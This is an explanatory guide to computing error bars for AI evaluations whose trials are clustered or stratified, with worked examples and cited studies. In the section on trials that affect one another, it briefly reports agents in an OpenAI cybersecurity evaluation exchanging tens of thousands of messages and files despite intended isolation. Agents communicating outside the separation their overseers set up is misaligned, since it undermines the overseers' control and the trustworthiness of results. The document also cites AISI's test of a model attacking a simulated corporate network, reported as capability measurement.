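# Error bars for AI evaluations whose trials are not independent or identically distributed

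## What an error bar on a test score claims

An AI evaluation is a test that runs an AI system on a set of items, scores each result and reports the average. Developers use these averages to choose between models and decide which to deploy. The items are almost always a sample. A coding test may hold a few hundred problems, and a different few hundred of the same kind would have given the same system a somewhat different score. An error bar is a range around the score that shows how far the chance selection of items could plausibly have moved it.

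Many published scores have no error bar. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of language-model tests, Miller (2024) observed that developers usually print the highest score in bold and do not necessarily check whether the lead could be due to chance. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) searched informally for psychology articles that reported how well language models classify text, and found that fewer than half gave any measure of uncertainty.

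The omission matters most for small tests, and good tests are often small because expert labels are expensive. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) cites a set of 510 annotated contracts that cost about $2 million to build, a machine-learning engineering test with 75 items, and a competition mathematics test with 15.

### From a success rate to an interval

This section and most of the later ones use an invented example. Evaluators test an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. They use 20 task families, each a group of closely related jobs, and run 10 trials in each. A trial is one run of the system on one test item, with a recorded score. The evaluators test ten families under routine conditions and ten under hard ones.

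| Condition | Task families | Trials | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 10 | 100 | 95 | 95% |
| Hard | 10 | 100 | 65 | 65% |
| Both | 20 | 200 | 160 | 80% |

The 80% is an estimate of p, the agent's true rate over all the cases the evaluators have in mind (the next section discusses which cases those are). The standard error measures how much this estimate would vary by chance. It is the standard deviation the estimate would have if the evaluators repeated the whole evaluation many times.

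They run it only once, so they have to work the standard error out from a single set of results. Count a success as 1 and a failure as 0. If a trial succeeds with probability p, its score has variance p(1 − p). Variances of independent scores add up, so the total over n trials has variance n × p(1 − p). Dividing the total by n to get the average divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The square root of that is the standard error. Nobody knows p, so the evaluators put the observed rate, written p̂, in its place:

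standard error = √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) = √(0.8 × 0.2/200) ≈ 0.028

Halving the error bar takes four times as many trials, because its width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials, n. For scores that can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, Miller divides the sample variance of the scores by n and takes the square root. Using the formula for 0-or-1 scores on fractional scores tends to make the error bar too wide, a mistake Miller found in the technical report on the Llama 3 models.

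Evaluators use the central limit theorem (the "CLT" in the title of Bowyer and colleagues' paper) to turn a standard error into an interval. Under this theorem, the average of many independent draws from one distribution approximately follows a normal, bell-shaped curve, whatever the distribution's shape, provided its variance is finite. In a normal curve, 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre, so the evaluators take 1.96 × 0.028, about 5.5 percentage points, on either side of 80% and report a 95% confidence interval from 74.5% to 85.5%. This is the naive interval, since the calculation ignores both the families and the conditions.

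The "95%" describes the method that produced the interval. If the evaluators ran the whole evaluation 1,000 times and computed an interval each time, about 950 of the intervals would contain p, provided the method works as labelled. The share that actually contain p is the method's coverage. Coverage falls if the intervals are too narrow, or if they have a sensible width but are centered on the wrong value. The evaluators cannot tell whether any single interval contains p. Bowyer and colleagues point out that a 95% probability of the true value lying inside one particular range is a property of a Bayesian credible interval, which starts from an explicit assumption about how plausible each value of p was before the test. People commonly misread confidence intervals this way.

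### Independent, and identically distributed

The formula for the standard error assumes that trials are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Trials are independent if no trial's result carries information about another's. They are identically distributed if they all come from the same distribution, which for pass-or-fail scores means that every trial has the same chance of success. A test can meet either condition without meeting the other.

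If all ten jobs in a task family start from the same spreadsheet, an agent that misreads the date format will probably fail all ten. The results are not independent, because one failure is evidence that the agent will fail the other jobs too. The variance of the total in the arithmetic above therefore needs a covariance term for every pair of trials in the family, which the naive formula omits. When these terms are positive on balance, as one would expect with a shared spreadsheet, the naive standard error is too small.

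Some real tests take several items from the same source. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark that measures how much prompt wording affects language models acting as judges, draws its 250 relevance items from 50 topics. Its 250 factuality items come from 125 source records, each of which supplies one accurate and one inaccurate statement. Error bars that ignore these shared origins are too narrow when the dependence is strong.

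The routine and hard conditions break the other assumption, that trials are identically distributed. Even if every trial used an unrelated task, so that the results were independent, each of the 100 routine trials would have a much better chance of success than each of the 100 hard ones, because the evaluators decided in advance which trials would be routine and which would be hard.

The fixed quota breaks the i.i.d. assumption; variation in difficulty alone would not. If the evaluators drew each item at random from one mixed pool, every trial would have the same chance of being hard, and so the same overall chance of success, and the trials would be i.i.d. Bowyer and colleagues write that results from two different sub-tasks of a large benchmark cannot possibly be i.i.d. That is true of benchmarks as people usually build them, with a set list of sub-tasks and a set number of questions in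 each, but not of questions drawn at random from the combined pool.

Unlike a shared spreadsheet, a fixed quota of routine and hard jobs makes the naive standard error too large when trials are independent. The formula treats the gap in success rates between routine and hard jobs as chance variation, even though every repetition would have the same mix. The quota can also center the interval on the wrong success rate. If nine in ten real jobs are routine, a test in which half the jobs are hard understates how often the agent will succeed.

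### Clusters and strata

In the invented test, the task families are clusters and the two conditions are strata. A cluster is a group of trials that share something affecting the score, and the groups in the test are a sample of many possible groups. A stratum is a known category of test conditions with a known or chosen weight in the population that the score describes, and the evaluators test every stratum.

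Imagining a complete rerun of the evaluation shows which differences add to the uncertainty. The evaluators would pick 20 other task families, and several might by chance involve spreadsheets with awkward dates. The score would change depending on which families were picked, so differences between families add to the uncertainty. The rerun would again include both routine and hard conditions, with 100 trials each, so the difference between conditions adds nothing to the uncertainty of an average with fixed weights.

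One test can contain both clusters and strata, and a cluster can span several strata. MGSM, which Miller uses as an example, gives a model the same grade-school mathematics problems in many languages. Each problem and its translations form a cluster, because the problems are a sample of the many that someone could have written. The languages are strata if the score is meant to cover only those languages. If the evaluators want to generalise to languages they did not test, the languages are a sample too and count as clusters, even though the data are the same.

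### Three intervals for a proportion

Even when every trial is i.i.d., the textbook interval, p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), can mislead evaluators. This interval, called the Wald interval, is poor mainly because it substitutes p̂ for p in the standard error. The substitution does the most harm when the observed rate is close to 0 or 1.

The routine half of the invented test has five failures spread over ten families, so at least five families had ten successes out of ten. If we treat the ten trials in one of those families as i.i.d., the observed rate is 1, the product p̂(1 − p̂) is zero, and the Wald interval runs from 100% to 100%. Yet an agent that fails one time in five would pass ten trials in a row about 11% of the time. With nine successes out of ten, the interval is 71.4% to 108.6%, which includes impossible values. Bowyer and colleagues found both defects in public results on a 20-question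 test in which models spell out strings with 26 tools, one for each letter, and on the 15 problems of a 2025 mathematics competition.

The Wilson interval, which goes back to a 1927 paper by Edwin B. Wilson, avoids the substitution. It consists of every candidate value of p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error computed from the candidate. Writing z for 1.96, the condition is (p̂ − p)² ≤ z² × p(1 − p)/n. This is a quadratic inequality in p, and the two roots are the limits:

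[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

*Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions* (Agresti and Coull, 1998) shows that the midpoint of the Wilson interval is a weighted average of the observed success rate p̂ and one half, and that for a 95% interval this is nearly the same as adding two imaginary successes and two failures to the data. For ten successes out of ten, the 95% Wilson interval is 72.2% to 100%.

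Clopper and Pearson's 1934 interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the normal curve. The lower limit is the value of p at which a result at least as good as the observed one would have a probability of 2.5%. The upper limit is the value at which a result at least as bad would have that probability. Ten out of ten has probability p¹⁰, so the lower limit solves p¹⁰ = 0.025, which gives 69.2%, and the upper limit is 100%. The interval guarantees coverage of at least 95% for every possible p, but it is wider as a result.

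Agresti and Coull computed the coverage of all three at the 95% level, averaged over true success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1:

| Trials | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64.1% | 95.5% | 99.0% |
| 15 | 81.9% | 95.3% | 98.0% |
| 30 | 87.5% | 95.2% | 97.3% |
| 50 | 90.1% | 95.2% | 96.9% |
| 100 | 92.2% | 95.1% | 96.5% |

Bowyer and colleagues reached almost the same answer by simulation. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1, generated 200 simulated sets of results for each rate at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and repeated this five times. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% Wald intervals covered the true rate 92.5% of the time, so they missed it 1.5 times as often as they should.

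Coverage varies widely around that average. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that when the true rate is 50%, the Wald interval has 95.1% coverage with 17 trials and 90.4% with 18. The extra trial lowers coverage because successes come in whole numbers. The interval contains 50% for any count from 5 to 12 with 17 trials, but only for counts from 6 to 12 with 18. Coverage can also drop sharply in large samples when the event is rare. For a true rate of 0.5%, it rises to 94.5% at 591 trials and falls to 79.2% at 592, because an interval built on a single occurrence no longer reaches 0.5%. An evaluator counting rare failures in several hundred trials faces this problem, and rules of thumb about when a sample is "large enough" for the Wald interval offer little protection against it.

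The choice between Wilson and Clopper-Pearson is closer. Brown and colleagues call Clopper-Pearson "wastefully conservative" and prefer Wilson or a similar Bayesian interval for up to 40 trials. Bowyer and colleagues also recommend Wilson or a Bayesian interval, while Anglin finds both Wilson and Clopper-Pearson reasonable. But Agresti and Coull report that Wilson's coverage falls well below the nominal level in two very narrow regions near 0 and 1. At 100 trials, it drops to 83.8% when the true rate is 0.2% or 99.8%. This hardly matters for most scores, but if the test is about a failure that should almost never happen, Clopper-Pearson's guaranteed coverage seems worth the extra width.

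For the invented agent, with 160 successes in 200 trials, the Wald interval is 74.5% to 85.5%, the Wilson interval is 73.9% to 85.0%, and the Clopper-Pearson interval is 73.8% to 85.3%. The corresponding limits differ by less than a percentage point. But all three calculations assume the 200 trials are i.i.d., and these trials came in 20 families under two conditions, with a fixed quota for each. The later sections cover whether the interval from 74.5% to 85.5% is credible.

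## Deciding what the score stands for and which trials are independent

Evaluators cannot judge the interval from 74.5% to 85.5% until they decide what the 80% score estimates. They have to choose a target population, the set of real or hypothetical cases whose average score they want to know. This choice also determines how much evidence they have, because the same 200 results can amount to 200 independent observations of one population but only 20 of another.

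### Ten attempts on one network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built a simulated corporate network and directed Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to take it over. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (AISI, April 2026) reports that the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

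For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the Wilson interval for the model's success rate is 11% to 60%. That rate is for this one network, with the budget AISI allowed (100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Ten more attempts by AISI would give different results on the same network, so the interval does not support the claim that the model could take over between 11% and 60% of corporate networks.

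Ten attempts on one network are almost no evidence about networks in general, and extra attempts on it would hardly help. Miller splits the variance of a score into a part that comes from which questions the evaluators happened to pick and a part that comes from the model answering the same question differently each time. In his worked example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, which makes the two variances 1/12 and 1/6. If networks varied in the same way, the standard error for the average over all networks, after k attempts on each of m networks, would be:

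standard error = √((1/12 + 1/(6k))/m)

Ten attempts on one network give a standard error of 32 percentage points, and a thousand attempts on that network only reduce it to 29. One attempt on each of ten networks gives a standard error of 16 percentage points. These figures are only an illustration, because nobody knows how the difficulty of real networks is distributed, but no number of attempts on a single network can reduce the 1/12 variance between networks.

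A month later, AISI tested a newer version of the model. It took over the same network in 6 of 10 attempts and a second network, which the earlier version had never completed, in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Pooling these gives 9 successes in 20 attempts and a Wilson interval of 26% to 66%, but the sample still contains only two networks.

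AISI also built its networks rather than drawing them at random from real ones. It points out that they have no active defenders or defensive tools and that the model is not penalized for setting off alerts. An error bar cannot account for these differences from real networks. AISI concludes more narrowly that the model is at least capable of attacking small, weakly defended company systems once it has access to the network. A few successes are enough to support a claim that something is possible, even when the success rate is very uncertain.

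### Finding the highest independent unit

Once evaluators have named the target population, they can look for the highest level of the test at which a rerun would make a fresh draw from that population. *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests* (Shi, Zhang and Shi, 2026) calls this the highest independent unit. Tests usually have several levels. In the invented test, the evaluators picked task families, then jobs within each family, then ran the agent once on each job.

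| Claim about the agent | What a rerun would change | Highest independent unit | Units in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its success rate on these 200 jobs | The agent's run-to-run variation | Run | 200 |
| Its success rate on other jobs from these 20 families | Jobs and runs | Job | 200 |
| Its success rate on other families of the same kind | Families, jobs and runs | Family | 20 |

Most people who read a score want to know how the agent would do on other families of jobs. The naive interval is too narrow for that purpose if jobs in the same family tend to succeed or fail together. It is too wide for a claim about these exact 200 jobs, because it includes differences in difficulty between jobs, which would stay the same in a rerun. In Miller's example, variation between questions makes up a third of the total variance, so removing it would shrink the standard error by 18%. The evaluators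 cannot make that correction with one run per job, because a single failure does not show whether the agent would fail the same job again.

The population also has to cover the ways a question can be phrased, which evaluators rarely think of as sampled. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that a benchmark score is an inference about capability, and that evaluators should state what they mean by capability before making that inference. They describe a test item as two draws, one of a question and one of its phrasing. Benchmark writers choose many questions but usually write only one phrasing for each, so they don't sample the many ways people would naturally ask it. Because language models are sensitive to wording, writing all the questions in one team's house style can shift every score in the same direction, and adding questions in that style will not reveal the shift.

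### When the test set is the whole population

Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of questions. Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025), in *LLM4SCREENLIT*, reject this for a common test in which a language model repeats the screening for a systematic review that humans have already finished. A systematic review tries to gather all the research on a question, and reviewers often have to screen thousands of abstracts. Because the model classifies every abstract in the review, Madeyski and colleagues argue that the researchers have the whole population, the standard error is zero, and the idea of sampling error is "meaningless".

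In one of their examples, the model Llama 3.1 8B screened 4,501 articles and found 82 of the 172 relevant ones, missing the other 90 (52%). Treating the 172 articles as a random sample gives a Wilson interval of 45% to 60% for the share missed. The interval isn't needed to say how much evidence this run missed in this review, because the count of 90 is exact.

The interval becomes useful if the reviewers plan to update the review next year and want to know how many of the new relevant articles the model would miss. Miller's approach permits this kind of claim, but it requires assuming that the articles already screened resemble a random draw from a population that includes the new ones. Nobody can fully check that assumption, since most of the population is hypothetical.

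Neither the zero standard error nor the interval from 45% to 60% supports a claim about reviews on other topics. Madeyski and colleagues accept that such claims need error bars, which they say researchers should base on the variation between reviews. They reanalysed a benchmark with 24 software-engineering reviews and 34,528 articles, in which accuracy ranged from 34% to 85% across reviews. A researcher predicting how models would do on a new review has 24 observations, one per review.

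They also accept intervals for measuring how inconsistently a model answers the same prompt, and for deciding from a random subset of abstracts whether to let a model screen the rest. The dispute is therefore narrower than the word "meaningless" suggests. Both sides could agree that a score on a fixed test needs no sampling error if the claim is only about that test. But people seldom care about just one set of questions, so Miller's approach seems the better default for AI evaluations.

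The advice in *LLM4SCREENLIT* against using binomial intervals for the random subset looks too strict. Madeyski and colleagues argue that abstracts are unlikely to be i.i.d., but random selection makes the sampled results very nearly i.i.d. however much the abstracts resemble one another. A small dependence remains because no abstract is picked twice, and it makes the usual interval for accuracy about 6% too wide for a sample of 500 out of 4,501.

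### Sampling and assignment decide whether to cluster

Clustered standard errors account for correlation between trials in the same group. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue that researchers should use them only if they sampled groups from a larger population of groups or assigned treatments to whole groups. They reject the usual justification, which is that trials in the same group are correlated. If neither condition holds, they advise against adjusting, even when doing so would change the standard error a great deal.

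Abadie and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated population of ten million units in 100 groups. A treatment raises the outcome by 1 in half of the groups and lowers it by 1 in the other half, so its average effect is zero. They sampled about 1% of the units completely at random, assigned treatment to each unit at random, and repeated the sampling 10,000 times. The clustered standard errors were more than ten times as large as the ordinary ones. The ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while the clustered intervals contained it much too often. The treatment effect differed greatly between groups, but each sample included about 1,000 units from every group, so the choice of groups added no uncertainty.

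Suppose the invented test covers a company with exactly 20 families of jobs, and the evaluators drew jobs at random within every family. The families are then strata, and clustering by family would make the interval too wide for a claim about that company, even if jobs in the same family have strongly correlated results. If the 20 families are a sample from several hundred, the evaluators should cluster by family. As with the languages in MGSM, they cannot tell from the results alone which case applies. For a plain average, they should decide whether to cluster based on how the families were sampled, because the correlation within families determines only the size of the adjustment.

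Some cases fall in between. If the company had 40 families and the evaluators tested 20, the standard adjustment would be somewhat too large, because it assumes the tested groups are a small fraction of all groups.

When evaluators compare two versions of a system, the way they assign versions to jobs affects whether they should cluster. If they give ten families one set of instructions for the agent and the other ten a different set, any difference between the instructions is mixed up with differences between the families, so the evaluators should cluster by family whatever population they have in mind. If they instead choose the instructions for each job by a coin flip, the assignment gives them no reason to cluster.

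### How trials depart from i.i.d.

In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) give two examples of robot tests that break the i.i.d. assumption. In one, researchers keep running the robot until they have seen enough good outcomes. In the other, the light changes between runs because the sun is setting. Vincent and colleagues recommend writing down the number of runs and the rule for choosing starting conditions before collecting any data.

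The table lists the departures evaluators are most likely to meet. The last column applies if they want to generalise beyond the cases they tested.

| Departure | Sign in the test log | Effect on the naive error bar |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers to one question | The same question identifier appears in several rows | Too narrow |
| Shared source text | Several items use the same passage, record or starting file | Too narrow if scores within a source are alike |
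| Overlapping time windows | Windows start closer together than their length | Usually too narrow |
| Deliberate oversampling | The share of trials in a condition differs from its share in real use | Centered too near the oversampled condition's score, and often too wide |
| Drift | Success rates change with the date, operator or software version | Centered on a mixture of old and new conditions, and often too narrow for a claim about other days |
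| Results-driven selection or stopping | Runs are missing, or the number of trials differs from the plan | Usually centered too high, with coverage below the stated level |
| Trials that affect one another | Trials share files, memory, accounts or messages | Can be too narrow, too wide or wrongly centered |

Repeated answers to the same question are the easiest to overlook, because running each question several times is good practice. Miller recommends it, but he averages the answers to each question and computes the standard error from those averages. An evaluator who asks 100 questions five times each has 100 observations for a claim about new questions. Treating all 500 answers as separate questions makes the standard error too small.

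Later sections deal with weighting for oversampled conditions, and with drift and early stopping.

### An audit of overlapping windows

Shi and colleagues measured how much overlapping windows damage evaluations of programs that recognise what a person is doing, such as sitting or climbing stairs, from the motion sensors in a phone or wearable. Researchers cut each recording into short windows and score the program on every window. If ten-second windows start every 2.5 seconds, an overlap of 75%, almost every moment of the recording appears in four windows. The test then has about four times as many windows as it would without overlap, all from the same recordings.

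Shi and colleagues simulated two classifiers that were each correct 80% of the time, so any significant difference between them was a false positive. A sound test at the 5% level should produce a false positive in about 5% of cases. They compared the i.i.d. calculation with a correction that adds the covariance between nearby windows and gives less weight to windows that are further apart.

| Claim and overlap | I.i.d. calculation | Corrected for nearby windows | One average per person |
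|---|---|---|---|
| These recordings, no overlap | 5.4% | 5.9% | – |
| These recordings, 50% overlap | 8.5% | 5.5% | – |
| These recordings, 75% overlap | 16.9% | 7.2% | – |
| New people | 72.4% | 66.2% | 5.5% |

For claims about the recordings themselves, the correction removed most of the excess false positives, but some remained at 75% overlap. A second simulation with fresh random numbers gave 16.9% and 7.9% at that overlap. For claims about new people, the correction was nearly useless. It accounted for the similarity between neighbouring windows but not for differences between people, and thousands of windows from the same few people do not reduce the uncertainty those differences create. Averaging each person's results into a single number brought the false positive rate close to 5%.

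That method can miss real differences. When Shi and colleagues made one classifier truly two points better, comparing personal averages detected the difference only 14.1% of the time. The other methods reported significant differences more often, including when there was no true difference.

Shi and colleagues then examined real predictions for two public datasets, one with 51 people and one with 22. Going from no overlap to 75% overlap multiplied the number of windows by 3.93 to 3.97. The information, measured by how much the variance of the estimated difference between classifiers fell, grew by a factor of only 1.75 to 1.94. Dividing the number of windows by four would therefore have overcorrected. The corrected intervals at 75% overlap were 1.22 to 1.66 times as wide as the i.i.d. ones. Without overlap, the corrected intervals for the larger dataset were narrower than the i.i.d. ones,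 because the i.i.d. formula had counted fixed differences between recording sessions as random variation.

In the dataset with 22 people, the width of the interval depended heavily on the target population. At 75% overlap, the estimated difference in accuracy between the two classifiers was 0.07 percentage points for both the recorded sessions and new people. The 95% interval ran from −0.36 to +0.50 for the recorded sessions and from −4.55 to +4.69 for new people, which is more than ten times as wide. An evaluator could say that the classifiers were about equally accurate on these recordings, but for new people the gap could be more than four points in either direction. The exact ratios between interval widths come from two datasets and two types of classifier, so they will not apply to other tests, and with only 22 people, even the wider interval is approximate.

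### When trials affect one another

When trials are clustered or use overlapping windows, some are still independent, and evaluators can base an error bar on those, but there may be no independent trials if the trials interfere with one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another.

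Clustering requires independent groups, and when agents in many trials communicate, the whole evaluation may be a single group. The average score would also estimate the wrong quantity if the evaluators wanted to know what an agent can do alone, since each agent could draw on the work of others. A wider error bar would not correct this second problem. The evaluators would have to isolate the agents and rerun the test, or make the claim about a group of agents and treat each separate group as one trial.

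Trials can also interfere with each other in much more ordinary ways. An agent may leave a finished file in a shared folder, which helps the next agent, or use up a shared account's request limit, which makes the next agent fail.

### Pseudoreplication and the test log

Many of these errors are examples of what other fields call pseudoreplication, counting repeated measurements of one unit as if they came from independent units. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) cite Hurlbert's term "sacrificial pseudoreplication" for one version, pooling repeated measurements from the same experimental unit. Their benchmark measures the cultural values that language models express in short scenarios. Eleven of its 20 models answered the same scenarios in English and Russian and at two settings for the randomness of their answers. Didenko and colleagues treat the scenario as the unit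 of analysis, so the extra answers do not count as extra scenarios.

Whether repeated measurements are pseudoreplicates depends on the claim they are used to support. Ten attempts on AISI's network are proper replicates for a claim about that network, but they are pseudoreplicates if we count them as ten observations of networks in general.

Evaluators can catch most of these problems by going through the test log before they compute anything:

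1. Which cases should the score cover: these items, other items from the same sources, or other sources?
2. At which levels did the evaluators draw a sample, and at which did they include everything? If they chose items by convenience, what reason is there to think that the items resemble the target population?
3. How many distinct questions, source files, recordings, people and task families does the log contain? If any of these numbers is far below the number of rows, which rows belong together?
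4. Did the evaluators assign prompts, tools or conditions to single trials or to whole groups?
5. Does each condition's share of the trials match its share in the target population?
6. Did anyone fix the number of trials in advance, and does the log include every run, even those that crashed or that someone repeated?
7. Do success rates change when the rows are in order of time, and did the model, the scoring method or the staff change along the way?
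8. What could one trial leave behind that another could use or trip over?

For the invented test, suppose the evaluators sampled the task families from a much larger set, planned all 200 trials in advance and reset the agent's files and memory after each one. They want to know how the agent would do on other families under the same two conditions. They therefore have 20 independent units, ten in each condition, but the naive interval is calculated as if there were 200.

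## Correcting the error bar when trials come in groups

For a claim about other families, the 200 results of the invented test provide as much information as 20 to 200 independent trials would, depending on how similar the results within each family are.

### The variance of a clustered average

Let σ² be the variance of a single score, and suppose any two trials in the same family have correlation ρ, so their covariance is ρσ². The total score of a family with B trials has a variance made up of B variances and B(B − 1) covariances, one for each ordered pair of different trials:

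variance of one family's total = Bσ² + B(B − 1)ρσ² = Bσ² × [1 + ρ(B − 1)]

The families are independent of one another, so these variances add up. Over n trials in families of size B, the grand total has variance nσ² × [1 + ρ(B − 1)]. Dividing by n² gives:

variance of the average = (σ²/n) × [1 + ρ(B − 1)]

The naive formula, σ²/n, omits the factor in brackets. This factor is the design effect, which is the variance of an estimate under the actual test design divided by its variance under simple random sampling of the same size. Leslie Kish introduced it in 1965 for surveys that interview several people in each neighbourhood, and Anglin applies it to tests of text classifiers in which one person wrote several of the texts. The corrected standard error is the naive one multiplied by the square root of the design effect.

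Statisticians call ρ the intraclass correlation and define it as the share of the total variance in scores that lies between clusters, here the families. This share is also the correlation between two trials in the same family. Each score is the family's success rate plus a remainder specific to the trial. Two trials in one family have only the family's rate in common, so their covariance is the variance of that rate across families. Dividing this covariance by the total variance, σ², gives the correlation.

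The effective sample size, n divided by the design effect, is the number of independent trials that would give the same precision as the trials actually run. The design effect is 1 when ρ = 0, so the effective sample size is n. If ρ = 1, all trials in a cluster have the same result, so the design effect is B and each cluster counts as one observation.

Even a weak correlation matters when clusters are large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates the design effect for safety tests with many prompts written from a few shared templates. With ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 for ten prompts per template and 3.4 for 25. At 25, the effective sample size is 29% of the nominal one.

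A single cluster, however large, can never provide more information than 1/ρ independent observations. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) rearranges the formula to show that matching n₀ independent observations takes n₀(1 − ρ)/(1 − n₀ρ) observations from one cluster. At ρ = 0.1, nine observations from one cluster match five independent ones and 81 match nine, but no number of them matches ten.

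### The interval for the invented test

Suppose the intraclass correlation across the 20 families is 0.30. The scores have variance 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the families' true success rates have variance 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.048, or a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. With ten trials per family, the design effect is 1 + 0.3 × 9 = 3.7, so the 200 trials give about as much precision as 54 independent ones. The standard error rises from 2.8 to 5.4 percentage points, and the 95% interval widens from 74.5%–85.5% to 69%–91%.

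| Intraclass correlation | Design effect | Effective trials | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 200 | 74.5% to 85.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 105 | 72.4% to 87.6% |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 54 | 69.3% to 90.7% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 36 | 67.0% to 93.0% |
| 1 | 10.0 | 20 | 62.5% to 97.5% |

More jobs from the same families would add little. At ρ = 0.30, 20 families can provide at most 20/0.3, or about 67, effective trials. Running 100 jobs in each family (2,000 trials in all) would provide only 65. Spreading the original 200 trials over 40 families, with five jobs in each, would provide 91.

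The example assumes a ρ of 0.30 only because it gives no results for individual families. Evaluators with a full log and families of equal size don't need ρ. They can calculate each family's success rate, take the standard deviation of the 20 rates and divide it by √20. In this example, the variance of the observed rates would be about 0.048 between families plus 0.112/10 for chance within them, or 0.0592. Dividing by 20 and taking the square root gives the same 5.4 percentage points.

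Evaluators who prefer the Wilson interval can replace n with the effective sample size, as Anglin does. With 54 effective trials, the interval runs from 67.5% to 88.5%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* cautions that this substitution is only a first approximation. The design effect corrects the variance, but 200 correlated trials do not follow the same distribution as 54 independent ones. The two intervals also treat the 20 families as a single sample, although the evaluators deliberately chose ten for each condition. Both intervals need a further correction because there are only 20 clusters. Later sections make both adjustments.

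### Miller's clustered standard error

Kish's formula needs clusters of equal size and a value for ρ. Miller's clustered standard error uses the scores directly. Let r be a trial's residual, its score minus the overall average. Then:

(clustered standard error)² = (naive standard error)² + (1/n²) × Σ rᵢrⱼ

The sum covers every ordered pair of different trials i and j in the same cluster. If both trials scored above average, or both scored below, their product is positive and widens the error bar. The product is negative if one scored above average and the other below. When results within clusters are unrelated, these products roughly cancel, and the corrected standard error is close to the naive one.

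For example, a reading test has three passages with four questions each. The model gets six of the 12 questions right, so its mean score is 0.5 and every residual is +0.5 or −0.5.

| Passage | Scores | Sum of squared residuals | Sum of products for different questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | +3 |
| B | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | −1 |
| C | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | +3 |
| All | 6 of 12 correct | 3 | +5 |

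Passage A has 12 ordered pairs of questions. Multiplying the two scores' deviations from the mean gives 0.25 for each pair, so the products sum to 3. In passage B, four pairs agree (0.25 each) and eight disagree (−0.25 each), so the sum is 1 − 2 = −1. The total across all passages is 5. The naive variance is 3/12², which gives a standard error of 14.4 percentage points. Adding 5/12² for the pairs raises the variance to 8/12² and the clustered standard error to 23.6 points. The design effect, which is the ratio of the two variances, is 8/3, so the 12 questions give about as much precision as 4.5 independent ones.

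You can get the same result more quickly by adding up the residuals in each cluster (+2, 0 and −2), squaring these sums, adding the squares and dividing by n². Software may give a slightly different number on a small set like this one. Miller divides by n in his derivation, but his formula for the naive standard error has n − 1, and using that version for the first term gives 24.0 points. The difference is negligible with thousands of questions. More seriously, three clusters are far too few for either figure to be reliable.

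The main alternative is a mixed model, a regression in which each cluster has its own random shift up or down. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that the two approaches recover the same covariance when the model's assumptions hold. They can differ when questions are nearly redundant in some passages but not in others, because the mixed model fits one between-cluster variance to all passages, while Miller's sum reflects each passage's own data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) favours mixed models because they can give narrower intervals than plain averages, as its *New Report* (2026), a summary of its statistical guide for AI evaluations, shows on a set of hard science questions. They also require more assumptions. Miller's formula seems the safer default when a test has plenty of clusters, since it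 doesn't depend on the mixed model being right.

### How much clustering changed three benchmarks

In 2024, Miller computed both standard errors for Anthropic models on three public tests. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM repeats each mathematics problem in several languages. Squaring his ratio of the two standard errors gives the design effect. The last column is the number of questions divided by the design effect.

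| Test | Questions | Clusters | Naive standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio | Effective questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 710 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but provides less than half as much information about the model's average score. Miller concludes that the confidence intervals for reading tests in the Llama 3 technical report were probably too narrow.

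The ratios differ because cluster size and correlation both vary. DROP has about 16 questions per passage, MGSM ten per problem and RACE-H just over three per passage. Putting these averages into Kish's formula gives an intraclass correlation of roughly 0.54 for DROP, 0.28 for MGSM and 0.09 for RACE-H. Neither cause alone explains a factor of three, since the ratio would be about 1.5 if RACE-H had DROP's cluster size or if DROP had RACE-H's.

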